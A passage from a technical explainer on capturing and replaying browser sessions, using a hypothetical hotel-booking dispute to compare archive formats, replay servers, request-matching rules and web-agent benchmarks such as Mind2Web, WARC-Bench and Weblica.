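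Neither format stores how the page looked. Seeing it requires replaying the recording, and a script may then request something missing from the recording. As a fallback, crocoite can add a script-free DOM snapshot to the WARC file. The snapshot displays reliably, but menus and links that depend on JavaScript stop working.

WebSocket messages are a gap in WARC too. The specification defines how to store HTTP responses but leaves the format open for most other kinds of address. lori (2021), a user of the ArchiveWeb.page browser extension, recorded a Sotheby's auction page. On replay the page loaded, and then everything except the header and footer disappeared. The extension's developer replied that the page stopped working without a WebSocket connection, which the extension did not capture at the time. A page can therefore be unusable on replay even if all of its text is in the archive.

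### Indexes and WACZ

A WARC file may be a gigabyte long, and its records are in the order in which the recorder wrote them. To find the room page, a program needs an index. Webrecorder, a project that develops open-source archiving tools, describes a common format called CDXJ, with one line per capture. Each line begins with a rearranged address and a timestamp. For the sample record they would be:

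```
example,hotel)/rooms/204 20260603140509412
```

Each line of the index begins with a modified web address. The indexing program puts the address in lowercase and removes "https". It also reverses the parts of the site's name so that all pages of one site are next to each other when it sorts the lines. The rest of the line gives the name of the WARC file and the record's position and length in bytes, digest, media type and HTTP status code.

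A replay program finds the address and time by binary search. It checks the middle line, discards the half that can't contain the address, and repeats, which takes about 20 steps for a million lines. It then jumps to the given position in the WARC file and reads only that record. The basic key does not include form data, so the keys for two POST requests to the same address differ only in time, and choosing between them requires request matching.

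It is easy to damage an archive by copying the WARC file and forgetting the index. Webrecorder's *Announcing WACZ Format 1.0* (2021) introduced a ZIP package that holds both. A WACZ file contains one or more WARC files, at least one CDXJ index, a list of pages with their addresses and times, and a manifest with the size and hash of each file. The page list matters because an index of a booking session might have a thousand lines, and perhaps six of them are pages a person would want to open.

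A WACZ file doesn't need a special server. The viewer reads the ZIP file's table of contents, loads the index and requests only the bytes it needs for one page. For this to work, the ZIP file must store compressed WARC files without compressing them again.

Bossaert reports in *Differences between WACZ- and WARC-file for X* that captures of accounts on X (formerly Twitter) replayed from the WACZ files but gave an error from the WARC files. Someone replying on the forum pointed to the index and page list in the WACZ package, and suspected that the bare WARC files would work better in pywb, a different replay system. A failed replay is weak evidence that the capture failed, since the same data may work in another program.

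WACZ is less established than WARC. Webrecorder describes its specification as a draft without official standing, but the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* documents the format, including an optional signature on the manifest. Without a signature, the hashes can reveal accidental damage, but someone who deliberately changes a page can also calculate new hashes.

### Recordings of the browser's own execution

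A recording of the browser's execution saves every outside input to the page (each eₜ in the notation used earlier), including when the operating system switched between different parts of the browser. To replay the session, a program starts the same browser code in the same state and supplies the same inputs at the same points, so the browser repeats its original calculations.

rr, a debugging tool that began at Mozilla, does this for programs on Linux, including Firefox. Replay.io applies a similar idea to recording a browser for web developers. A developer can stop the replay at any point and look at the program's variables, or work backwards from a price on the page to the line of script that put it there. In the hotel case, this could show that the new terms had reached the browser but that the script had not yet displayed them when the click arrived. None of the other records could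 show this so directly.

These recordings can be very large, and making them can slow the browser down, which may change when things happen on the page. Replaying them usually requires the same build of the browser and a compatible processor, so they are a poor choice for settling a dispute that might come up in ten years. They can also contain passwords and anything else that was in the browser's memory.

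The recording is detailed, but it covers only what happened in the original session, so it cannot support actions the agent did not take then. It also leaves out the language model and the harness, which run outside the browser.

### Comparison

"Hidden text" in this table means text that had reached the browser but was not visible, such as the contents of a closed panel.

| | Appearance | Hidden text | Working scripts | POST bodies | WebSocket messages | Browser storage | Timing |
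|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and video | Exact, for the area captured | No | No | No | No | No | Good in video; screenshots need timestamps |
| MHTML and SingleFile | Close, at one moment | If in the DOM | Usually no | No | Only their effect on the page | No | Time of saving |
| rrweb | Close, over the whole session | If in the DOM | No | No, but may include typed text | Only their effect on the page | No | Page changes and user actions, in milliseconds |
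| HAR | Only by loading the page again | If bodies are saved | Saved if bodies are; may fail on replay | Optional | In Chrome's own field | Cookies, unless removed | Detailed, for each request |
| WARC and WACZ | Only by loading the page again | Yes | Saved; may fail on replay | Yes, in request records | No standard method | Cookies sent or set during recording | Start of each capture |
| Execution recording | Reproducible in the same browser | Yes | Yes, but only along the original path | Yes | Yes | Whatever the browser read | Exact order of events |

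Of the parts of a page, browser storage is the one these methods save least well. Besides cookies, sites can keep data such as a shopping cart or a half-finished booking in local storage and in small databases inside the browser. This data may never cross the network during the session, so HAR and WARC files can miss it completely. Someone who controls the browser can export it before the agent starts and save it as a separate file.

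### Where the recorder sits

What a recording contains also depends on whether the recorder runs inside the browser's own tools, in an extension, or in a proxy between the browser and the internet.

Chrome has a debugging protocol that lets other programs control it and read its network traffic. A recorder that uses this protocol receives responses after the browser has decrypted them, and can match each request to the page that made it. It can also save screenshots and the DOM at the same time. Webrecorder's *Use new browser-based archiving mechanism instead of pywb proxy* explains why Browsertrix Crawler moved to this method. It was more flexible, was more accurate on sites that use HTTP/2 (a newer version of HTTP), and did not require a program to intercept encrypted traffic. It also allowed the crawler to skip requests from background pages.

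Recording from this position does not capture the traffic exactly as it was sent. In the forum thread *Is it true*, a user asks about a claim that Webrecorder's extension cannot capture headers and transfer encoding correctly because it uses the debugging protocol. The developers reply that the extension saves all the headers the browser reports, which in their experience have been fairly complete. They agree that the browser has already removed the transfer encoding, a way of dividing a response into pieces for sending, but add that most WARC files contain decrypted data anyway. These differences don't affect the wording of a hotel's cancellation terms, but they do mean that "raw traffic" is usually the wrong description of a WARC file.

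A recorder inside the browser can also start too late. Chrome's network panel records requests only while the developer tools are open, according to Emelianova's *Network features reference*, so someone who opens them after noticing a strange price has already missed the response that delivered it. A recorder that starts early can still miss messages. *Early WebSocket messages can be missing in the Network tab*, by holyfoek, reports a Firefox bug that hid the first message in more than half of attempts on one computer. If a page receives its starting price in that message, the record will contain the updates but not the starting price.

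An extension can also use the debugging protocol, as ArchiveWeb.page does. It runs in a person's everyday browser with their existing logins, so if the agent works in that browser, the hotel's customer could record the session without the vendor's help. The customer can't install the extension if the agent works in a remote browser that the vendor controls. Browsers also block extensions from some built-in pages.

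A proxy works with almost any browser because it only needs the traffic. Most traffic is encrypted, so a proxy such as mitmproxy has to decrypt it, save it and encrypt it again, and the browser must accept the proxy's certificate. The proxy can record every tab and every background request, including requests made before a page opened. However, it cannot record anything that stays inside the browser, such as clicks, local storage or files loaded from the cache. It also misses responses that a service worker, a script the site installs in the browser, serves from its own store. Since the proxy makes its own connection to the server, a site that screens for automated visitors may treat it differently from a normal browser. The proxy would then accurately record a page that the agent would not have received without it.

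### Keeping the pages and the actions together

Web archives normally store pages but not what a visitor did on them. We need both for an agent session, and existing formats can hold them. wpull's *WARC Specification* describes how the wpull crawler saves a snapshot of the DOM as a resource record and links it to a log of the steps taken before the snapshot. An agent's harness could do the same for each click. Webrecorder also allows additional files in a WACZ package if the manifest lists them, so the agent's log, its screenshots and the model's outputs could be stored with the pages, each with its own hash.

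The times in these files must also be comparable. If the harness and the browser run on different computers whose clocks differ by two seconds, the combined record can put the hotel's price change after the click when it came before. To estimate the clock difference, the harness can load a page with a unique code in its address at the start and end of the session. The code appears in both the action log and the network recording, and the difference between the two times recorded for each load gives the estimate.

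## How does a replay server answer a page from a recording?

When someone opens the hotel's saved room page in a browser, a program called the replay server answers the browser's requests from the saved files. Most of its work is request matching, which means deciding which saved response answers each request. If it picks the wrong one, the page may look normal but show the price for another night.

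### One page load, step by step

Suppose the customer's recording is a WARC file with an index, and an investigator enters the address of room 204 in the replay browser. The browser sends a GET request for `https://hotel.example/rooms/204`. The replay server converts the address into the lookup key `example,hotel)/rooms/204`, using the same rules as the indexing program, and searches the index for that key. If the index lists several captures of the page, the server normally picks the one closest to the date the investigator chose. It then reads that record from the WARC file and returns the saved status code, headers and HTML.

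The server looks up the page's stylesheets, images and scripts the same way, and then any data the scripts request. The short WARC record shown earlier had the price in the HTML, but many sites load prices separately. Suppose a script on this page requests the current rate and writes it beside the "Reserve" button.

A request with no line in the index is a miss. The server can then return an error, look for a similar request in the recording, or contact the live site. *Jawa* (Goel, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a single failed request can leave many other files unfetched. If the missing file is a script, for example, the browser never sends the requests that the script would have made.

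### Replay with the original addresses

The saved HTML still contains URLs from the hotel's website, so an ordinary browser would load the images, scripts and prices from the live site. A replay tool can prevent this by redirecting the browser's traffic or by rewriting the URLs in the page.

Chromium's *Web Page Replay*, a tool for measuring Chrome's speed on pages that stay the same between tests, redirects the browser's traffic. The tester starts Chrome with a setting that sends every web request to a server on the same computer. The address bar still shows hotel.example, and the page's scripts read the same address as they did originally. As with a recording proxy, the tester has to make Chrome accept the server's own certificate for encrypted pages. According to *WebPageReplay*, part of the documentation for the speed-testing tool sitespeed.io, a test visits each page once to record it,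 then loads it from the recording as many times as needed, with a simulated network delay.

Playwright intercepts the requests of the browser it controls and answers them from a HAR file, so it doesn't need a separate server. According to Playwright's *Mock APIs*, the address and method must match exactly, and the submitted data must also match for POST requests. If several entries match, Playwright uses the one with the most matching headers. Chrome's default export leaves out the cookie headers, so Playwright has fewer headers to compare when it replays one of those files.

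Both tools also let developers edit a recording. In the Playwright documentation's example, a developer changes a saved list of fruits by hand and then checks that the page shows the new entry. This is useful for testing, but it means a page can replay without errors from an altered file.

### Replay with rewritten addresses

Public web archives can't rely on redirected traffic. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha (2026) explain in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages* that some visitors can't set up a proxy, that all would have to accept the archive's certificate, and that some company networks don't allow it. Archives therefore change the addresses in the page. An archive might serve the room page at `https://archive.example/20260603140509/https://hotel.example/rooms/204` and change every link and image address on it to the same form.

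pywb, an open-source program that many archives use, does this in two stages. pywb's *Rewriter* explains that the server rewrites addresses in the HTML, stylesheets and headers before sending them to the browser. It leaves the addresses in scripts for later, because a script may not put an address together until it runs. For example, the hotel's script might join `/api/rates?room=` to the room number.

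To catch these addresses, pywb inserts a script called wombat, which runs before the page's own scripts and replaces the browser functions that can send requests. When the hotel's script calls `fetch`, the usual function for requesting data, it gets a substitute that changes the address to the archive's form and then calls the original function. Browsers do not let scripts replace some built-in objects, such as `document`, which represents the whole document, so pywb wraps each of the page's scripts in a block of code where the name `document` refers to a substitute. ReplayWeb.page, another open-source replay program, rewrites pages in a similar way but runs entirely in the visitor's browser, where a service worker answers the requests.

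These substitutes do not always behave like the originals. On a page from the Smithsonian's postal museum website, a script compared an original object with its substitute, and the mismatch caused an error. The script stopped before loading the pictures, so they were missing from the replay even though they were in the archive.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They started with recordings of 100,000 pages from sites of widely varying popularity and built a tool to compare what scripts wrote to each page during recording and replay. They dropped about 17,000 pages that did not match the original even when pywb replayed them through a proxy without rewriting. These pages had other problems, such as incomplete recordings or missing WebSocket support. The researchers tested 80,000 of the rest, and rewriting damaged 15% of them. After they fixed four common bugs with pywb's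 developers, the share fell to 9%. ReplayWeb.page damaged 10% of a sample of 2,000 pages, and more than half of its problems did not occur in pywb. These rates are approximate because the tool makes mistakes. When the researchers checked 100 pages that it had flagged in pywb and 100 that it had passed, 8 or 9 of the flagged pages were fine and at least 4 of the passed pages were damaged.

On about a third of the damaged pages, the main fault was a broken function, such as a menu that would not open. In the hotel dispute, if the "Rate details" panel failed to open on replay, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent could not have read the terms.

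Redirecting the traffic is usually better for replaying an agent's session, because the investigator controls the browser and can make it accept the replay server's certificate. It also keeps the original addresses, which many harnesses pass to the model along with the page. pywb supports this in its proxy mode.

### Why scripts request addresses that nobody saved

Even with the original addresses, a script may build a different address each time it runs. Suppose the hotel's rate request includes the check-in date, the number of nights, the current time and a session token that the script makes from random numbers. The first line below is the recorded request, and the second is the request the same script sends when an investigator replays the page three months later.

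```
/api/rates?room=204&checkin=2026-06-12&nights=2&ts=1780495510&sid=9f3a61c2
/api/rates?room=204&checkin=2026-06-12&nights=2&ts=1788256800&sid=5be07d14
```

`ts` is the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Both `ts` and `sid` are volatile parameters, which are parts of a request that differ on every visit. The recording contains the right answer, but an exact search for the second address won't find it. If the hotel's server had put the token in the HTML instead, the token would not cause a miss, because the replayed page would contain the same one.

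Values that change between recording and replay can appear anywhere in an address. HackerNoon's *HARmageddon is cancelled* reports that Playwright's strict matching has trouble with a random `request-id` after the question mark and with a user's identifier in the middle of the path, which causes a miss when a different test user logs in. *Paper Summary* (2025), by WS-DL, a web archiving research group at Old Dominion University, describes an advertisement whose script put a random value in the site name, so ignoring everything after the question mark would not have helped.

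### Fixing the clock and the random numbers

A replay tool can make scripts build the same addresses again by controlling the values they read. In an older version published by Chromium, the script that Web Page Replay inserts into pages replaces the browser's random number function. The first 25 calls return 0.462, the next 25 return 0.562, and so on. The script also replaces the clock with one that starts at a set time, usually that of the recording, and moves forward 50 milliseconds after every 25 readings. Because each value repeats many times, two scripts can often run in a different order and still get the same numbers.

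Some pages don't work properly with these values. If a page uses random numbers to name its elements, several elements could get the same name. A countdown on a held room would barely move, because the clock advances only when a script reads it. In conference slides about his work on Jawa, Goel (2023) shows a page that broke once everything that varied between loads was made constant.

The inserted script may not run, because some sites allow the browser to run only scripts that carry a one-time code. A Mozilla replay script reads this code from the site's response headers.

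The method is most reliable when the tool also controls the clock and random numbers during the recording. That is easy for a speed test but less suitable when an agent is making a real booking, because if every session used the same "random" token, the hotel's server might confuse two customers or reject the second. If the customer recorded the session without these controls, an investigator can set the clock to about 14:05 on 3 June, but the script may read it a second too early or too late. The original random number is lost unless it appears in the recorded requests.

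The alternative is to record the values that the scripts read, as the execution recordings described earlier do. The developers of WebKit, Safari's browser engine, describe a design that saves the events that start a piece of code, such as clicks and timers, and the values that code reads as it runs, such as the time and the page's cookies. This keeps the page's original behavior, but the recorder has to be part of the browser engine.

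### Choosing what to ignore

When the values can't be controlled, the server has to recognize that two different requests are equivalent. It removes some parts of each request and builds a key from the rest, then answers a new request with the response to a recorded request that has the same key. If it removes too little, equivalent requests get different keys and the server finds no match. Removing too much gives the same key to requests that need different responses, so the server can return the wrong one.

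Suppose the agent in the hotel case first looked at a two-night stay from 13 June, at $129 per night with free cancellation. It then looked at a two-night stay from 12 June, at $142 and non-refundable, and booked it. The recording has one response for each date. During the replay, the investigator opens the page for 12 June.

| Parameters kept in the key | What the replay shows for 12 June |
|---|---|
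| `room`, `checkin`, `nights`, `ts`, `sid` | No price, because `ts` and `sid` are new |
| `room`, `checkin`, `nights` | $142, non-refundable, as recorded |
| `room` | $129 with free cancellation, if the server uses the first match |

In the last row, the page shows the terms for another night beside the dates 12–14 June. It loads without an error and looks complete, so an investigator could conclude that the agent booked a refundable room and the hotel later changed the terms.

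A server can also search for the most similar recorded request instead of following fixed rules. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It treats all characters alike, so a change from 12 June to 13 June counts as 1, while a completely new eight-character token can count as 8. Suppose a replayed request for 12 June has a token that shares no characters with the one recorded for 12 June, but happens to match the one recorded for 13 June in two positions. If the timestamps differ equally, the 13 June request is closer by one, and the server returns the wrong price.

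pywb combines exact and loose matching. pywb's *Fuzzy Match Rules* (2014) recommends loose matching for addresses that contain a timestamp or another value made in the browser. In the program's code, pywb first searches for the exact key. If that fails, it looks for a rule written for the site, which can list the parameters that must agree. For the hotel, a good rule would require the same `room`, `checkin` and `nights`. Without a specific rule, pywb falls back on general ones. For many file types, and for requests that submit data, these can accept any recorded address that is identical up to the question mark. That is usually harmless for a logo, but a request for one night's rate could get the answer for another.

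The site is the best source on which parameters matter. It can send a No-Vary-Search header, which lists the differences between addresses that do not affect the response. In Mozilla's code, the browser can use this header to reuse saved responses, and without it addresses must match exactly. A replay server could follow the header too, if the recording contains it.

### How often this happens

Goel and colleagues measured how often pages request different addresses on a second load. They loaded 3,000 archived pages from 300 sites three times each from local copies, first on a desktop computer, then imitating an iPhone 6, and then with the desktop settings again. Between the two desktop loads, where the clock and random numbers were the main differences, 52% of pages requested at least one different address. Between the desktop and phone loads, 72% of pages did.

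They then tested two kinds of loose matching, one that ignored everything after the question mark in the URL and one that used Levenshtein distance. Either removed almost all the misses between the two desktop loads. Neither worked as well between the desktop and the phone, because the pages often requested entirely different files. The New York Times, for example, loaded a video player script only on phones. Someone replaying an agent's session should therefore use the same browser type and screen size as the original.

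They based their archiving system, Jawa, on these results. It keeps the device's properties constant on replay and uses loose matching to deal with clocks and random numbers. In a test that recorded pages on a desktop and replayed them on an emulated phone, the Internet Archive's methods left 7% of requests unanswered on the median page and 36% on the page at the 95th percentile. With Jawa, both figures were zero. In a sample of 150 pages, all 224 menus, tabs and similar controls they tried by hand still worked.

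These results apply to pages that people mostly read. Ignoring everything after the question mark assumes that it doesn't affect the response, but on the hotel site it contains the check-in date. Counting unanswered requests also doesn't show whether the answers were right. Goel and colleagues checked this separately by comparing screenshots, and all but 54 of the 3,000 pages matched exactly. The other 54 differed because of animations and other content that varies between loads. But the screenshots covered page loads, not searches for different dates.

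Jawa also discards some third-party scripts that are unlikely to work in an archive, such as those that manage subscriptions or check for automated visitors. This helps reduce storage by 41%, but a record of an agent's session should keep those scripts because they may explain why the agent got stuck.

### How Weblica builds its rules automatically

Writing rules by hand is practical for one hotel site but not for thousands. *Weblica*, which Apple researchers published in May 2026, automates the rule writing to produce training material for agents that operate websites from screenshots.

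An agent based on the model Qwen3-VL-32B first carries out a task on a live site while Playwright records all the HTTP traffic, including every parameter. The system then plays the session back. When a request matches nothing in the recording, the system finds the most similar recorded request. Parameters that differ between the two are candidates for removal. In the hotel example, the system would pair the two rate requests above and report `ts` and `sid`.

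The system uses these reports to generate rules for each site, which can remove values from addresses, headers and submitted data. If the strictest key matches nothing, the system tries looser ones. It also generates made-up responses for requests that are not essential to the page, such as those that send visitor statistics.

To test the rules, the system plays the session back with no network access, so that no response can come from the live site. It keeps a recording only if an agent completes the task offline. The tasks came from a collection covering 146,000 websites, and 15,600 recorded environments passed. A task could also fail this test because the agent made a mistake, so the ratio of these figures, about 11%, isn't the share of websites that can be replayed.

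The comparison step could remove a parameter that matters, such as a check-in date. Many hotel sites set this date to tomorrow by default. If the system recorded the page on one day and played it back on the next, `checkin` would differ between the two requests and could look volatile, like `ts`. Setting the clock to the recording date during playback would avoid this. The final test might not reveal the mistake, because an agent can complete a booking task with the wrong night's price.

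For training, this may matter less than having many pages that work. The researchers also had a coding agent write synthetic websites, and used 2,560 of them for training. They compared a model trained only on recorded sites with one trained only on synthetic sites. This table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed on three benchmarks that use live websites. Qwen3-VL-8B is the model they started from.

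| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B | Trained on recorded sites | Trained on synthetic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6 | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| WebTailBench (less common tasks) | 21.8 | 30.2 | 33.5 |
| DeepShop (shopping) | 24.1 | 35.8 | 34.2 |

Synthetic sites gave better results on two of the three benchmarks. Recorded sites led on DeepShop, but the lead is small given that the score of 34.2 has a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three repeats. Synthetic sites may have done better because they have working code for actions nobody took during a recording, but the comparison doesn't test this. Early attempts to mix the two kinds of site gave no further improvement.

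The researchers describe the recorded sites as a narrow and partial view of live websites. The recordings do not change over time, do not capture everything a complex web application can do, and exist only for sites that replay reliably. The synthetic sites also differ from real ones. Apple has continued to use both kinds. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a more general agent on them, partly because local copies avoid the delays and blocking that disrupt training on live sites.

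### Strict and permissive replay

A strict replay server returns a saved response only if the request matches a recorded one exactly, or under rules someone approved in advance. Otherwise it reports a miss. A permissive server tries to return a response even without such a match.

Playwright is strict by default and aborts a request that matches nothing in the HAR file. Playwright's tests also cover a "fallback" setting that sends such requests to the real network, which can mix current content into an old page. According to Chromium, the first version of Web Page Replay was also strict and returned a "404 Not Found" error for anything outside the recording. pywb is permissive unless the operator turns off loose matching. Weblica is permissive in its matching but strict about the network.

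Even tools with similar rules can return different responses. The browser automation tool ferridriver, which imitates Playwright, uses the first recorded entry with a matching address and method. Suppose the hotel site sent its rate requests by POST, with the dates in the submitted data instead of the address. Playwright would compare the data and distinguish a request for 12 June from one for 13 June, but ferridriver, under its rule, would return the first recorded response for both.

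Permissive replay suits an archive's visitors, who would rather see a slightly different version of an image than a gap. It also suits training, where one missing statistics file shouldn't end a task. For an investigation, however, a wrong answer is worse than none. In the hotel dispute, a strict replay leaves the price blank, so the investigator knows that something is missing and can find the rate request for 12 June in the recording and read the response. A permissive replay might show $129 with free cancellation, and nothing on the page would give the investigator a reason to check.

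Strict replay often leaves some requests unmatched, since about half of the pages in the Jawa measurements requested at least one new address on a second load. The investigator can begin with exact matching and list the misses. Many will be for advertisements or visitor statistics and can go unanswered if the relevant part of the page still works. For the rest, the investigator can add one narrow rule at a time, such as "ignore `ts` and `sid` in rate requests", and log every response the server returns under it. pywb's code makes this log easier to produce because it marks loose matches as `is_fuzzy`.

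The investigator can also test a rule on the recording by applying it to all the recorded requests and looking for pairs that now have the same key but different responses. A rule that ignores `checkin` would fail, because it gives the requests for 12 and 13 June the same key although the responses contain different prices, $129 and $142. A rule that ignores only `ts` and `sid` would pass.

This test can't find every bad rule. If the agent had looked only at 12 June, the recording would have a single rate response, and a rule that ignores the date would create no conflict. Repeating the agent's original actions would also show the right price. The error would appear only if the investigator chose another date, because the page would show the 12 June price for every night.

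Exact matching is also not enough when the page sent the same request twice and got different answers. For example, if the terms changed between two identical requests for a rate, the server has to use the times or order of the recorded answers to choose between them.

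## What happens when an agent is run again on frozen pages?

A good replay server can reproduce the hotel's pages as the original agent clicked through them. But an agent that makes its own choices on those pages may request something nobody recorded, and it may choose differently even when every page is the same. Benchmark builders have faced the problem of unrecorded requests since at least 2017, because they wanted to test agents on real websites that would not change between tests.

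### World of Bits: training on cached traffic

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform on which agents learned to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Crowdworkers wrote tasks and demonstrated them on real websites. The platform cached the HTTP traffic from the demonstrations and later answered the agents' requests from the cache. The agents therefore used an offline approximation of each site, limited by the traffic that had been cached.

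Some of the agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by receiving a score after each attempt, so the platform needed an automatic way to judge success. For form-filling tasks, it compared the values in the submitted form with the correct ones. For questions, it checked whether the agent had picked out the part of the page that contained the answer. Neither check depended on the steps taken, so an agent could fill in the fields in any order. Submitted forms never reached the real site, so an agent could practice booking a flight thousands of times without buying a ticket.

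### Mind2Web: one saved page at a time

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, covered many more sites but did not let the agent navigate them. They collected 2,350 demonstrations on 137 websites. These are the recordings that Xue and colleagues later found were often out of date. For each demonstration, Deng, Gu and colleagues saved the pages as MHTML files and DOM snapshots, the network traffic as a HAR file, and a trace of the whole interaction.

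The test uses the saved pages one at a time. At each step, the model receives the task, the saved page and the demonstrator's earlier actions. It has to name an element on the page and an operation, such as clicking the element or typing specific text into it. The step counts as correct if both match the recording. The test then moves on to the next saved page, whatever the model answered.

Suppose the demonstrator searched for a hotel by entering the city and then the dates. A model that tries to enter the dates first fails the first step, although its search would have found the same hotels. So does a model that opens a list of cities instead of typing the name. Deng and colleagues accept equivalent elements on the same page, which helps when two buttons do the same thing, but they acknowledge that the test can still fail a model for taking another valid path.

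A model completes a task only if it matches the recording at every step, and the average task has 7.3 steps. The model with the best step score, a version of Flan-T5, got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from websites it had trained on, but completed only 5.2% of the tasks. If it had a 52% chance of getting each of seven independent steps right, it would complete about 1% of tasks. The actual figure is higher, probably because some tasks are short or easy.

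The method can also make a model look better than it is. The test always restores the correct page, so the model never has to detect and recover from its own wrong clicks.

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) scored four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, first against the recordings and then on the live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had succeeded. They updated old dates and replaced tasks that had become impossible. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed under each scoring method.

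| Agent | Every step matches the recording | At most one step differs | Succeeds on the live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4V, choosing from a list of elements | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4V, with a person carrying out the actions it described | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 |

GPT-4V with the list of elements completed 3 of the 90 tasks when scored against the recordings and 34 on the live sites. Flan-T5 did slightly better than GPT-4V against the recordings but completed only 8 tasks live. It had trained on Mind2Web's demonstrations, so it may have learned the annotators' habits as well as how to complete the tasks.

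Allowing one mismatch does not solve the problem. It puts Flan-T5 far above its live score and leaves GPT-4V far below its own, so no fixed correction can convert frozen-page scores to live scores. In the hotel dispute, therefore, differing from the recorded clicks does not by itself make a new run worse.

### WARC-Bench: pages that respond

To judge an agent by its result, a tester needs saved pages that respond to what the agent does. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is such a test, built from web archive (WARC) files. It includes recordings of 29 real websites, including GitHub, Zendesk and Google Earth, and 62 sites generated by a language model. Each environment consists of one WARC file and a starting address.

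The tasks are small web tasks, such as choosing a date, moving a slider or finding a figure in a table, that a person can do in 1 to 20 actions. Of the 438 evaluation tasks, 238 are for development (60 on real sites and 178 on synthetic ones) and 200 are for testing, all on real sites. Another 1,059 synthetic tasks are for training.

A small replay program serves the archive to a Chromium browser that Playwright controls. Every run starts from a fresh copy, so changes an agent makes in one run can't affect the next. Nothing the agent does reaches the real website.

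A script checks whether the agent succeeded. For example, one task requires a departure date of 21 March 2025. When the agent stops, the script reads the date stored in the page's date picker and compares it with `03/21/2025`. The result is the same whether the agent typed the date or clicked through the calendar. For other tasks, the script checks the final address or compares the agent's answer with a stored one, such as a total towing fee of $657.

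Date pickers suit this kind of test because they usually run entirely in the browser once the page has loaded. However, the script checks only what its author thought of, so an agent that set the right date but accidentally changed the number of passengers would pass the date check.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Development, synthetic sites | Development, real sites | Test, real sites |
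|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 84.3 | 81.7 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 83.0 | 78.9 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, after further training by Srivastava and colleagues | 87.6 | 78.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 72.7 | 61.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 64.2 | 51.7 | 37.3 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview (March 2025) | 62.2 | 49.4 | 33.8 |

These scores are for models from mid-2025 and earlier, so they don't show what agents can do at the end of 2026, but the comparisons within the table are still useful. The specially trained Qwen model beat Claude Sonnet 4 on synthetic sites but trailed it by more than 12 points on the test set, so a good score on synthetic pages is only weak evidence of good performance on real ones. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 81.7% of the real-site tasks in the development set but only 64.8% in the test set, which suggests that the test scores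 were low partly because the tasks were harder.

The harness also made a large difference. All the models in the table except OpenAI's computer-use-preview used a simple harness that Srivastava and colleagues wrote, which passes the model screenshots and up to five earlier steps. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64.8% of the test tasks with this harness, but only 47.2% with Anthropic's own computer-use setup. Someone who reruns the hotel agent with the right model but a different harness may therefore be testing quite a different agent.

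Many of the failures look like mistakes an agent could also make on a live site. Some models did not close a pop-up that covered the page. Claude Sonnet 4 typed a date with the year first into a field that required another format, and in another task it typed a new value without deleting the old one.

Other failures can come from the archive. If an agent takes an action that needs a file the archive lacks, the replay server shows an error. URL parameters that change between requests also need special handling. Recorders often cannot archive sites that use Cloudflare's protection or otherwise block robots, so the 29 real sites were selected from those that record well. Booking sites often try to keep robots out, so the hotel is a less promising candidate than a help page on GitHub.

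### Off-path actions

An off-path action needs a response that nobody recorded. An agent can do many new things without leaving the path, because the browser may already have what it needs. Suppose the recording contains the hotel's room page with rates for 12 and 13 June. A new agent might try any of these actions:

| Action | What the browser needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll down to the terms | Nothing new | Works |
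| Open "Rate details", if its text arrived with the page | Nothing new | Works |
| Change the date to 13 June | A recorded response | Works if request matching is correct |
| Change the date to 14 June | An unrecorded response | Error, blank price or a wrong match |
| Open the hotel's separate cancellation policy | An unrecorded page | Error |

A recording of one session covers only a small part of a site. If every page has 30 links, there are up to 27,000 ways to make three clicks, and the recording contains one of them. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to leave the recorded path. If each action has a 95% chance of being covered by the recording, the agent has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of getting through 12 steps without taking an action that isn't covered.

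The error changes what the agent does next. The original agent got a working page at that point, or never went there. The new agent may decide that the hotel's site is broken, try another hotel, or book the room without checking the terms. Its actions after the error are a reaction to the replay, so the investigator can learn little from them about how the agent would behave on the real site.

Ishmam and Marino considered testing agents on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine but decided against it because it holds only a finite set of saved states. An agent that goes anywhere else gets an error. The archive also limits how fast visitors can load pages, which rules out running many tests at once without permission. Akkil and colleagues likewise object that cached copies of real sites severely restrict an agent's freedom to explore.

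Frozen pages work better when the obstacle is part of the test. *AgentHeal* (2026) examines how agents look for an alternative when they cannot access a page. In one part of the benchmark, a program replays recorded responses at their original addresses. It also supplies each site's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may fetch, and an imitation web archive where the agent can search for copies of pages. The tester has chosen the obstacle in advance, and the benchmark is meant to measure how the agent reacts to it.

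Discarding every run that hits an unrecorded page can bias the result of an investigation. Suppose an investigator runs the hotel agent 20 times. In 8 runs, the agent tries to open the separate cancellation policy, which is missing from the recording, and the investigator stops the run. In the other 12, the agent makes a booking, and 9 of those bookings are non-refundable.

The agent chose the non-refundable rate in 9 of the 12 finished runs, or 75%. But in the 8 stopped runs, the agent was checking what the dispute is about, so it may have been less likely to make the mistake. If none of those runs would have ended in a non-refundable booking, the true share is 9 out of 20, or 45%. If all of them would have, it is 17 out of 20, or 85%. The investigator should report this range and say how many runs left the recording.

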